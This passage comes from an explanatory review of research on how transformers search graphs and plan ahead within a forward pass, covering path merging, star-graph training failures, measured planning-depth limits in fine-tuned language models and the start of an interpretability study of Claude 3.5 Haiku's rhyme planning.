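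Search usually means examining alternatives, but on short paths this network examines none, because each step has only one possible result. Maltoni and Ferrara make the same distinction when they say that the network works backwards instead of implementing a full search. The register tokens are closer to search, since they produce several partial paths, only some of which prove useful. But the network works out these partial paths in advance in case they are needed, and does not compare them as competing routes to the goal.

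"Planning" fits better than "search". At R, the network represents the goal and the nodes on the way to it, and uses them to choose A. This planning is limited, though, because nothing in the account suggests that the network keeps its plan from one token to the next.

Working back from the goal is harder in a graph where a node can have several predecessors, because the backward search also branches. Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained a six-layer network, with four heads per layer, on graphs where every node can be reached from every other. Heads in its first three layers seemed to step back from the goal in the same way, and other heads appeared to look both forwards and backwards along the edges. When there are several routes to the goal, such a network has to track more than one chain at a time. The group found its many interacting heads too difficult to interpret by hand and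 turned to trees instead.

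## Graph search in small transformers, and its failure on larger graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on graphs in which a search can branch in either direction. With carefully designed training data, a network learned to choose the right next step almost every time, apparently by following all the branches in parallel. But as the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and bigger networks did no better.

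The graphs are directed and acyclic, which means that every edge has a direction and no route along the edges returns to where it began. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by a start vertex and a goal vertex ("vertex" is another word for node). The network must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. One of the paper's examples would read roughly like this:

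4→1 , 8→3 , 3→6 , 8→4 , 2→3 | start 8 : goal 6

The answer is 3. The network outputs only this one vertex, so any search has to fit into a single forward pass.

The task is equivalent to finding proofs in a simple logic. Each vertex stands for a statement, such as "Alice is a mammal", and each edge stands for a rule, such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur". A path from the start to the goal is a proof. A language model that writes a proof one step at a time faces the same problem whenever it can apply more than one rule. It has to look ahead within a forward pass or risk choosing a rule that doesn't lead to the goal.

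### Measuring lookahead

Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of each problem by its lookahead:

$L=\min\{|P|,\ \max_i|S_i|\}$

P is the path from the start to the goal, the $S_i$ are the other paths that leave the start and don't meet P again, and the vertical bars denote the number of edges. A network can identify the correct branch either by finding the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end, and the lookahead is the number of steps needed by the shorter method. In the example, the correct path (8→3→6) and the wrong one (8→4→1) both have two edges, so the lookahead is 2. If the edge 4→1 were missing, the lookahead would be 1, because one step would show that 4 is a dead end.

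At the first fork in the AI Safety Camp group's printed maze, this formula gives a lookahead of only 3, even though the goal is another 20 moves away.

### Training data without shortcuts

The researchers generated graphs in three ways. For the naive distribution, they arranged the vertices in a line and gave each one up to four parents, chosen at random from the vertices to its left. The lookahead in these graphs is usually 1 or 2. Longer lookaheads are exponentially rarer, and those above 6 almost never occur, so a network can get nearly every training example right by checking a step or two.

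In the star distribution, several branches of equal length extend from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Long lookaheads are common in these graphs, but their structure is too regular. The start is the only vertex without a parent, and every other vertex has exactly one. A network could learn to depend on those facts, which don't hold in other graphs.

The generator for the balanced distribution chooses a lookahead L uniformly, so long lookaheads are as common as short ones. It then builds a roughly star-shaped graph, with a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and other branches from the start, usually with L or L + 1 edges, so that length doesn't reveal the right branch. It also adds a chain of random length leading into the start, so the start often has a parent too. Finally, it adds more vertices, each with up to three parents and three children, and preferentially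 connects them to vertices that already have many edges. This produces a few highly connected vertices and makes the number of edges at a vertex a poor guide to the answer. The construction removes the shortcuts that the researchers had identified, but it hasn't been proven to remove all shortcuts.

The main experiment used six-layer networks with one attention head per layer and graphs of up to 41 vertices. Each network trained on 883 million examples generated during training, and the researchers removed any that also appeared in the test set. The architecture was that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, except that each token could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. This makes a randomly ordered list of edges easier to use. An answer counted as correct if it lay on any path to the goal.

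These are the percentages of correct answers on unseen graphs, with the last six columns showing balanced graphs by lookahead:

| Trained on | Naive | Star | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
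| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The network trained on naive graphs scores very well when tested on other naive graphs, but its accuracy falls sharply between lookaheads 4 and 5 and does not recover at longer ones. At lookaheads of 14 or more, a 41-vertex graph has room for only two branches of the required length, so guessing between them would be right about half the time.

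The star-trained network got at least 92% right at every lookahead on balanced graphs, but only 65% on naive ones, even though naive graphs need little lookahead. A likely reason is that many vertices in naive graphs have several parents, which never happens in a star, though the paper does not test this. Only the network trained on the full balanced distribution did well on every test, scoring at least 96%.

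The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 got 99% right at lookahead 13 and 96% at 14. Its accuracy fell to 84% at 15 and 67% at 16, and was close to chance from 17 on. Having only six layers can't explain the drop, because a network of the same design handled lookahead 20 when its training included such cases.

### Path merging

Saparov and colleagues proposed that their networks solve the task by path merging. Take a chain of nine vertices, 1→2→…→9, and suppose the network has to establish that 9 is reachable from 1. A network that followed one edge per layer, like the tree-climbing network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, would need eight layers for these eight edges. In path merging, each vertex keeps a set of vertices that are reachable from it. At every layer, it takes a vertex at the far edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. If $R_\ell(v)$ is the set held at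 vertex v after layer ℓ, and u is the farthest vertex in it, then

$R_{\ell+1}(v)=R_\ell(v)\cup R_\ell(u)$

Suppose every set extends r edges ahead. Then u is r edges away, its own set extends another r edges, and the combined set extends 2r. The first layer reads the edges themselves, which gives r = 1, and each further layer doubles the reach:

| After layer | Vertex 1 merges with | Set at vertex 1 | Reach in edges |
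|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 to 9 | 8 |

The fourth merge works only because vertex 5 has already collected vertices 5 to 9 in the same way. All the vertices have to build their sets in parallel, including those that turn out to be irrelevant. After ℓ layers, the reach is at most $2^{\ell-1}$ edges, or 32 for six layers.

When a path forks, the set can grow along both branches, so the network can wait until the end to choose between them, by finding the child of the start whose set contains the goal. In the five-edge example, the set at 3 contains 6, but the set at 4 contains only 4 and 1. This is search in a fuller sense than the climb up a tree, because the network examines wrong branches as well as the right one. However, the sets are the same whatever the goal is, so most of the computation is combining single edges into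 longer connections.

The procedure works equally well in reverse, with each vertex collecting the vertices from which it can be reached. The network trained on the full balanced distribution seems to do this. On 100 graphs with lookahead 9, each vertex mostly copied information from one vertex back along the correct path in the first two layers, two back in the third, and four back in the fourth. These distances match those for vertex 1 in the table above. The pattern was less orderly in the network trained on shorter lookaheads, where some layers apparently worked forwards and others backwards. The direction may depend on the random values at the start of training.

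### Reconstructing the computation

To test whether the networks merge paths, Saparov and colleagues developed a method for recovering the computation behind a single answer. It starts in the last layer, at the token where the network gives its answer. They set each attention weight there to zero, one at a time, reran the network, and checked whether its score for the original answer fell by more than a threshold. They also tried raising each weight to the largest value in its row. This second test matters because a token sometimes attends to every other token except one, and the low weight then carries the information.

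They repeated this in the earlier layers and kept each attention operation that affected either the answer or the important operations in the last layer. To find what each operation depended on, they replaced one vertex number in the prompt with an unused one, or blanked out the information about one position, and measured whether the two tokens involved still matched as strongly. Finally, they worked upwards from the first layer, keeping an operation only if the information it needed could have arrived through operations already accounted for, and dropped any that had no path to the output.

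The method requires so much computation that it is practical only for small networks. By the researchers' formula, testing one feature on one prompt takes about 98,000 forward passes through a six-layer network with 128 input tokens.

Researchers tested for path merging on 2,000 prompts by looking for operations in which one vertex's set merges into another's. A prompt counted as explained if an unbroken series of these merges carried information to the final token about every vertex on the correct path. The network trained on the full balanced distribution met this criterion on 92% to 99% of prompts, depending on the lookahead. An untrained control network with random parameters met it on only 0% to 5%, so the method doesn't find path merging in just any transformer.

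It is less clear that the merges explain the network's answers. The researchers also analysed the network trained on naive graphs. At lookahead 5 they found path merging in 88% of prompts, but this network chooses correctly only 26% of the time at that distance. Information about every vertex on the right path can evidently reach the final token without producing the right choice. The analysis also discards operations that don't fit the expected categories, so it could miss another procedure running alongside the merges, and the researchers acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may contribute on some examples. They don't report a more direct test, which would be to edit the sets, for instance by adding the goal to the wrong child's set, and check whether the answer switches.

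Many of the merges were also smaller than they could have been. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. For example, joining {1, 2} to {2, 3} extends the reach by an edge, while joining {1, 2} to {2} adds nothing. In the network trained on the full balanced distribution, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal. Training didn't favor larger merges because the network had more layers than it needed for graphs of this size.

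The researchers think this explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on longer ones. A network that always doubled its reach would go past 12 automatically, but one that merges just enough for its training examples might not. This explanation seems plausible but incomplete. In the network trained on shorter lookaheads, 65% to 80% of merges were maximal, only a little below the range for the network that could handle lookaheads of 20. Since the overall shares are so close, which particular merges fall short probably matters more.

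### Larger graphs and wider networks

In a second set of experiments, Saparov and colleagues measured how often training finds the algorithm. They trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs with maximum sizes from 9 to 49 vertices. At each size they made 14 attempts, each with a different random seed (starting values for the parameters) and 236 million examples. They counted an attempt as successful if accuracy on the training distribution reached 99.5%. As the graphs grew, the share of successful attempts fell towards zero. Error on unseen graphs also rose at an increasing rate, even for the best of the successful networks.

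The difficulty is in learning the path-merging procedure, not in a shortage of layers. Eight layers of path merging could in principle reach 128 edges, while the lookahead in a graph of 49 vertices can be at most 24, since the right path and a wrong branch of the same length both have to fit. The difficulty varies a great deal between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

To see whether larger networks learn more easily, the researchers held the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and increased the width of the vectors. They trained four networks, ranging from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, with four seeds each. All of them tended to get stuck at a poor solution before finding a good one. The wider networks reached the poor solution sooner, but size had no clear relation to how long they took to get past it.

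The result doesn't seem to depend on the unusual attention. When the researchers let tokens attend only to earlier ones, larger graphs were again harder and larger networks did not help. They saw a similar pattern on graphs of up to 30 vertices when they replaced each edge with a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

### Searching one step at a time

Saparov and colleagues also tried two versions of the task in which the network writes out the search one step at a time.

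One was depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then returns to the most recent vertex that still has an untried child. In the five-edge example, suppose the search has visited 8, 4 and 1. Vertex 1 has no children and 4 has no others, so the search returns to 8 and visits 3 next. The prompt contains the graph and the vertices visited so far, and the network predicts the next one without having to work out in advance which branch contains the goal.

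Three layers were enough for the network to learn this at every graph size tested, up to 47 vertices, but it had more difficulty as the graphs grew. In a comparison of networks with 0.4 million to 47.2 million parameters on graphs of up to 35 vertices, the larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall because they used more computation on each example.

Training data again made a large difference. In a separate test, a seven-layer network was perfect when it could continue the search without backing up, but its accuracy fell to 56% when it had to back up two vertices and to 15% when it had to back up 15. Backing up that far was rare in its training data. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited vertices during training raised accuracy to at least 87% at every distance. This did not solve the failure on larger graphs, because those experiments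 already included every possible distance equally often.

At each step of the other approach, selection-inference, the network selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child, then infers one such child. After visiting 8, 4 and 1, for example, it should select 8 and then infer 3. Four-layer networks did worse as the graphs grew, up to 45 vertices, and extra parameters again did not help. Surprisingly, on large graphs they were good at selection but poor at inference.

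Inference should be the simpler task because it requires no lookahead. The network only has to find an edge that leaves the given vertex and check that the vertex at the other end is not on the list of visited vertices. Trouble with this task suggests that some of the difficulty with larger graphs comes from looking up edges in a longer list. If so, the experiments on next-step prediction may also understate how well these networks could search a large graph once they had read it correctly.

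### Will scale help?

The paper's abstract concludes that increasing model size alone is unlikely to produce robust search abilities. But its final section acknowledges that *much* larger models might learn to search, and names two remedies the researchers did not try: curricula, which introduce easier problems before harder ones, and looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's. The largest network had 60.4 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a modern language model, and the comparison at 31 vertices varied only the network's width. Every training run in the graph-size experiment stopped at 236 million examples, whereas the six-layer network that mastered graphs of up to 41 vertices was trained on almost four times as many. Failure at a given graph size therefore means that the network did not learn within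 236 million examples, and the experiments don't show how much more training would help.

Later work further supports the finding that training data matters. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of vertices in a graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on random 20-vertex graphs like those in training, but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains. Two layers should have been enough, since they can identify connected vertices up to nine edges apart, the longest distance in those chains. Adding layers did not fix the problem.

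Ye and colleagues traced the failure to training graphs that contained longer distances than the network could cover. The correct algorithm can't find connections over those distances, so the network reduces its error by guessing that two vertices with many edges are connected. The guess usually works in random graphs but fails on the chains. When the researchers removed the graphs with longer distances, networks of the same design learned to handle the chains. Training graphs could also be too easy. A one-layer network that could cover three edges did not learn to do so if its training graphs never required more than two. This resembles the network that trained on lookaheads up to 12 and failed soon after they exceeded that range.

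Their account doesn't explain why success became so rare on larger graphs. The eight-layer networks had enough layers for every example in the balanced distribution, so the cause can't have been examples that needed more layers.

There are now some theoretical results on curricula. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that training on a suitable curriculum can produce a two-layer mechanism for depth-first search, which fits the finding that three layers were enough in practice. The proof holds the first layer fixed and relies on a highly symmetrical set of training graphs. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer trained first on trees one level deep, then on trees with two levels. After the first stage, the transformer doesn't reliably move back up once it has tried all the children of a vertex below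 the root. It learns to do so in the second stage, and the resulting search extends to deeper trees. Both results concern search over many steps, so they don't show that a curriculum would help a network complete the search in one pass.

The closest test of that is *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), which trains language models on artificial graph problems with controlled lookahead. As its title indicates, the curriculum extended the reasoning models could do without writing it out, but only up to a limit. Extra hidden computation may also help. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), the number of edges leading into each candidate answer strongly influenced models that answered directly, but had much less effect on models that ran additional internal steps.

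*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) adapted the generator from Saparov and colleagues to test language models that write out their reasoning, with 2 to 16 branches at each lookahead. On an older set of graph problems, these models did far better than a previous generation of language models. The new, harder set was needed partly because ordinary problems seldom require much lookahead, a point that *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* also makes about real-world reasoning data. In that respect, the text language models learn from is closer to the naive distribution than to the balanced one. A model trained on it could do well on most problems and still fail abruptly on one that requires looking further ahead than usual, as the network trained on naive graphs did at lookahead 5.

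## Star graphs and the limit on planning depth

Saparov and colleagues' networks learned to search when their training mixed short lookaheads with long ones. The branches of a star graph are equal in length, so training only on star graphs with the same branch length removes that mixture. Every example then needs the same lookahead, and the network has no easier cases to learn from first. Transformers trained this way can fail on graphs of only nine nodes. Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction or the task itself causes the failure. The same graphs are now also used to measure how far ahead large language models can plan in one forward pass.

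### The shortcut in teacher forcing

The task comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A star with three branches would read roughly like this:

E→F , S→A , H→I , D→E , B→C , S→H , I→J , S→D , A→B | start S : goal F

The answer is S, D, E, F. Three edges leave S, and nothing near S shows which of them leads to F. Under teacher forcing, the network learns each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in front of it:

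| Path so far | Token to predict | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| S | D | tracing F back to E, and E back to D |
| S, D | E | finding the edge that leaves D |
| S, D, E | F | finding the edge that leaves E |

Only D requires planning. For the other tokens, the network can look up the one edge that leaves the node it has just received. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

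Once a network has learned the shortcut, it predicts E and F perfectly, so they stop contributing to its training. Only D still contributes, and its signal is all-or-nothing because a correct first lookup doesn't improve the prediction if the second one is wrong. If each of l lookups could use any of |C| candidate operations, a blind search would have $|C|^l$ combinations to try, or 10,000 with ten candidates and four lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network that tends to repeat one operation would have only ten possibilities to try. Tracing a branch does repeat one operation, but an ordinary transformer has separate parameters in each layer, so it has to learn that operation several times.

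Researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of each shape: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a non-transformer architecture that passes a running state along the sequence. On new graphs with up to ten branches, all three did about as well as picking a branch at random. The researchers then supplied a randomly chosen first node in place of the correct one. Except on graphs with 20 branches, the networks followed that branch to its end at least 95.9% of the time, wherever it led.

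On star graphs, the error comes at the first step. If the network receives the correct first node, it almost always completes the path, even when the path has 40 nodes. This differs from the common complaint that a language model's small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% error rate per token has a more than 86% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, but it has still learned the task.

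Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two remedies. One was to have the network write the path backwards from the goal, so that every token needs only one lookup. The other, called teacherless training, replaces the earlier path nodes in the input with a dummy token, so the network has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. These are GPT-2 Large's percentages of correct paths, with depth meaning the number of edges from the centre to the end of a branch:

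| Training | 2 branches, depth 4 | 2 branches, depth 19 | 5 branches, depth 4 | 10 branches, depth 4 | 20 branches, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Reversed path | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

During teacherless training, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the network learned to work backwards. But the method is unreliable, since the small transformer learned only the simplest graph this way and Mamba learned none.

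Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but do not test, that the same shortcut affects more natural tasks. For example, a model trained on novels might learn to write a resolution that follows from the preceding events without learning to plan those events with the resolution in mind.

### Easier versions of the same problem

The shortcut harms learning indirectly, by removing the chance to learn the route from the other nodes on the path. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained networks to predict only the first node, so the shortcut played no part. Still, at depth 4, none of 11 training runs succeeded with two, three, four or five branches. Bachmann and Nagarajan also explain the harm this way.

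Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several ways to make the task learnable for ordinary language-model transformers, which attend only to earlier tokens. One was to hide some of the earlier path nodes during training or replace them with random ones, much as Nolte and colleagues did with mazes. In the example above, if D is hidden, the network can't find E by looking up the edge that leaves D. It can find E by going back one step from F, which is also the first step in finding D. Other ways were to train the network to predict all the remaining nodes at every position, to name a node partway along the branch as the goal, and to use branches of different lengths. Training on trees whose branches forked also helped, even though the test graphs were stars.

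Frydenlund argues that all these methods work by giving the network easier versions of the same problem. The easier versions supply the training signal that the shortcut uses up, so the methods don't have to remove the shortcut. This matches Maltoni and Ferrara's explanation of how a network could learn to climb trees under teacher forcing.

None of the methods works reliably as branches become longer or more numerous, within a range of two to five branches and depths of 4 to 14. Results also depend on details of the setup. Another team had found that naming intermediate nodes as goals didn't help. When Frydenlund repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the original ones, the method worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

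One negative result led Frydenlund to question whether the task tests planning. Before giving the answer, the network had to write a list pairing each branch's first node with its last. It learned to put the first nodes in the required order but could not match them with the right ends, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Making the list involves no choice between branches, so the difficult part seems to be reconstructing a branch from shuffled edges. As with climbing trees, this is a good objection to calling the task a test of search but a weaker one to calling it a test of planning, because a network that traces the route back from F still uses later steps to choose D.

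More recent work has looked for the backward route inside such networks. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares two-layer transformers on a tiny star with two branches and one node between the centre and each end. The first layer of the network trained to predict two tokens at a time attends sharply to the goal while computing the middle node. The network trained to predict one token at a time shows no such pattern. An eight-layer transformer trained to predict several tokens at a time showed similar attention on stars with five branches.

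### One depth at a time

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (*The Depth Ceiling*, 2026) used star graphs to measure how deep a plan a model can learn to make without writing out any steps. The model outputs only the first node, so it must do all its computation in one forward pass. It trains on graphs of a single depth. On a star graph, depth is the same as Saparov and colleagues' lookahead. The tests begin at depth 3 because at depth 2 the answer is the node next to the goal.

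Guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, so Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score. For k branches, it is

$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. The researchers test each model with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and credit it with latent planning capacity at a given depth if its skill is significantly above zero for at least one of these branch counts. The significance level is strict, at one in 100,000, but the accuracy needed can be as low as 26% with ten branches and 100 test graphs.

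To find how deep a plan a model can learn, they start from the untrained or pretrained model and train it at depth 3. If it succeeds, they go back to the same starting point and train it at depth 4, and so on until it fails. Besides a small transformer with 1.6 million parameters, they fine-tuned (trained further) four open-weight Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column below shows how deep a model could go after training at its own deepest successful depth:

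| Model | Training graphs per setting | Deepest depth learned directly | Deepest depth above chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | at least 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | at least 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 8 or 9 |

The two figures for GPT-4o differ because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives a maximum of eight steps, but the main text says GPT-4o stayed above chance four steps past its training depth, which would be nine.

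Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, so they gave it three solved examples in each prompt and switched its reasoning off. Its average skill was 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6. The model performed above chance at depth 7, but not at depth 8.

They present the small transformer's success at depth 3 as contradicting Bachmann and Nagarajan's complete failure, but Bachmann and Nagarajan's shallowest graphs had depth 4, where the small transformer fails too. Larger versions, with up to 32 layers, eight attention heads or vectors four times as wide, stayed at chance at depth 4, and some did worse at depth 3.

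Large models handle many branches much better than the small transformer, which couldn't handle ten branches even at depth 3. Every fine-tuned language model could. The number of nodes doesn't explain the depth limit. GPT-4o fails on a graph with 13 nodes, two branches and depth 6, but solves one with 31 nodes, ten branches and depth 3.

### How firm are the limits?

Differences in the amount of training data complicate the comparison between models. GPT-4o had 100 training graphs per setting, a thousandth of what the small transformer had. It was also above chance at depth 4 before fine-tuning, so it did not have to discover the whole strategy from an all-or-nothing signal. Fine-tuning raised its maximum depth by one step, as it did for Qwen3-8B, which went from depth 3 to depth 4. The results therefore don't show how much deeper a large model could learn to plan with as much training data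 as the small one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limit but doubt that data alone would be enough, because performance drops so abruptly from one depth to the next.

The results at depth 5 are also less regular than a single depth limit would suggest. Qwen3-32B solved the task almost perfectly with four and five branches but was at chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o failed only with four branches. Some of these failures may be due to unlucky seeds, since Frydenlund found that training runs differing only in random seed can succeed or fail on this task, and Xu and colleagues report only one score for each setting.

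The small test sets probably also hide some ability. Without solved examples, GPT-5.4 gets credit for depth 5 but not 6, because none of its five scores at depth 6 passes the threshold on its own. But all five are positive, with skills between 0.10 and 0.23. Together they amount to about 208 correct answers out of 500, which is very unlikely to be chance, since guessing would give about 138.

### Two stages of training, and evidence for backtracking

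The small transformer's training usually has two stages. In the first, it learns to name any neighbour of the start, which raises its accuracy to chance. In the second, it either finds the strategy and jumps to nearly 100% accuracy on new graphs, or keeps improving on its training graphs by memorising them while its accuracy on new ones stays at chance. With ten branches, it doesn't complete even the first stage. The fine-tuned language models go through the same two stages, and when they fail, it is always in the second.

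To find out what the successful small transformers had learned, Xu and colleagues measured where the last token, which produces the answer, directs its attention. Their backtracking ratio is the share of its attention to edges that falls on the correct branch, added up over all layers. Attention spread evenly across k branches would give a ratio of 1/k. The ratio stayed close to 1/k in networks that failed and was substantially higher in those that succeeded with three or more branches. With four and five branches, the attention maps also showed earlier layers attending to the goal and later ones to edges progressively nearer the start.

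This resembles the climb that Brinkmann and colleagues found in trees, but the evidence is weaker. They swapped activations between inputs to test whether each step mattered, whereas the backtracking ratio only describes attention. The ratio can also miss a successful strategy. With two branches, the network solved depth 3 perfectly, yet its ratio was 0.50, the value that evenly spread attention would give. Xu and colleagues suggest the network might follow one branch forwards and choose the other if the goal isn't there. It might also join edges at earlier positions, as in path merging, so that the last token has little left to trace. The ratio can't distinguish these possibilities.

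The language models' mistakes provide separate evidence that they work backwards. When Xu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on deeper graphs than they had trained on, many wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the start, like E instead of D in the three-branch example. This suggests that the models trace back from the goal and stop too soon. Models that had only learned to name a neighbour of the start never made this kind of mistake.

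For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of errors were of this kind. The model had trained at depth 3, where going back two nodes from the goal always gives the right answer. At depth 4, the same rule would give the second node of the correct branch, so the model may have learned to take a fixed number of steps. Models that learned depth 4 or 5 can't have relied on a fixed count, because they were also nearly perfect at shallower depths. They made a smaller share of these on-branch errors, and Xu and colleagues suspect that more capable models learn several strategies at once.

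### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues report that direct training at depths 6, 7 and 8 never got a language model above chance, although their detailed results stop at depth 6. Qwen3-32B, however, was above chance at all three depths after training only at depth 5. This contrast is their main reason for distinguishing between discovering a strategy and executing it. Training at depth 6 doesn't find parameters that work at that depth, even though training at depth 5 does, because at depth 6 the model gets no useful signal until it can already do nearly everything right.

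In a control experiment, the models were trained to write out the route from the goal back to the first node. The language models converged within about 20 training updates and were then almost perfect, even at depth 20. The small transformer also solved most of these graphs, but it failed at depth 20 with ten branches. This shows that the task is easy when a model can write down its steps. It shows less clearly that discovery is the obstacle, because writing also makes execution easier. Each forward pass has to go back only one step, and the text records the position.

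Another experiment with the small transformer better separates discovery from execution. Xu and colleagues first trained it to write the whole backward route, then removed the written steps one at a time until only the answer was left. With two branches, the resulting network solved depth-6 graphs perfectly in a single forward pass. The same design had failed to learn depth 4 from answers alone, so its problem there was discovery. With three or more branches, the method did not get the network past depth 3. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, which means that both discovery and execution can be obstacles for a small network.

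### Does mixing depths explain the difference?

Saparov and colleagues' six-layer transformers were nearly perfect at lookaheads of 15 and more, far beyond anything in the table above. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the mix of graph depths in the training data. A deeper star requires more repetitions of the same lookup, so a network trained on both shallow and deep graphs can learn the lookup on the shallow ones and then extend it to the deep ones.

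Frydenlund's experiments directly support this explanation. Ordinary transformers that had failed when branch length was fixed learned the task when it varied, on the same kind of graph and still under teacher forcing. Varying the number of branches did not seem to help, so the benefit does not come from variety in general.

But the two sets of experiments differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues' main networks could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and trained on 883 million newly generated graphs. Xu and colleagues' small transformer trained on the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times, which makes memorisation more likely. More data can't be the whole explanation, since Frydenlund's networks failed at depth 4 even with 100 million new graphs of a single depth.

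The order of the edges also matters. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, all the branches had the same length, but the edges of each branch were listed in order from the centre outwards, mixed in with edges from the other branches. An ordinary transformer could learn this task without shallower graphs in its training data. In this order, it can attend from each edge back to the previous one on the same branch, so it could pass the name of the first node along the branch to the goal. When the edges are shuffled, the transformer needs one rule for when the preceding edge comes earlier in the list and another for when it comes later.

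Training on a mixture of depths helps, but a network can sometimes learn without one, and the depth at which single-depth training fails depends on how the graph is presented. Xu and colleagues did not train their own small transformer on mixed depths with everything else unchanged, which would be the most direct test. Another simple test would be to take a model that has already learned depth 5 and continue training it at depth 6, instead of starting again from the original model. If their explanation is right, the model should learn depth 6, because it already solves some depth-6 graphs.

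### What the limit means for written reasoning

Xu and colleagues infer that if similar limits hold for other kinds of reasoning, models will have to write out complex plans, which would make monitoring their chain of thought more worthwhile. They acknowledge that they studied only one artificial type of graph and could not fine-tune the most capable models.

Star graphs are also unusual because they contain no partial clues. In tasks such as writing code or proving theorems, a model can often use a rule of thumb to make some progress that training can build on. Those tasks also come in easy and hard versions, as Frydenlund's successful training sets did. A model might therefore learn to plan further ahead on them than it does on stars of a single depth.

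## Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing its rhyme before writing the line

Writing a rhyming couplet is like finding a path through a star graph, in that a good first step depends on where the path has to end. A model that starts the second line without having chosen a rhyme may reach the last word with no option that both rhymes and makes sense. Unlike star graphs, verse is part of the ordinary text that language models learn from.

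Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes such couplets. They found that the model often represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line, and that these representations affect how it writes the line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and choosing a word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end.

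### Building a readable copy of the model

A typical neuron in a transformer's MLPs responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate Claude's MLPs. It resembles the sparse autoencoder that Spies and colleagues used on maze networks, except that it predicts an MLP's output from its input. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reading from one layer can also contribute directly to later layers. The transcoder had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at any time. The researchers labelled features by reading passages that activate them.

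The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs. They keep Claude's own attention, running Claude on the prompt, recording how strongly each position attends to the others, and treating those values as fixed. The direct effects of features on one another then simply add up, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the score of each possible next token. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt. The researchers remove the weak contributions and group features with related meanings by hand.

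One of the paper's simpler graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that works alongside the two-step route.

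The graph describes the copy, so it provides only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers test this hypothesis by changing the same features in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

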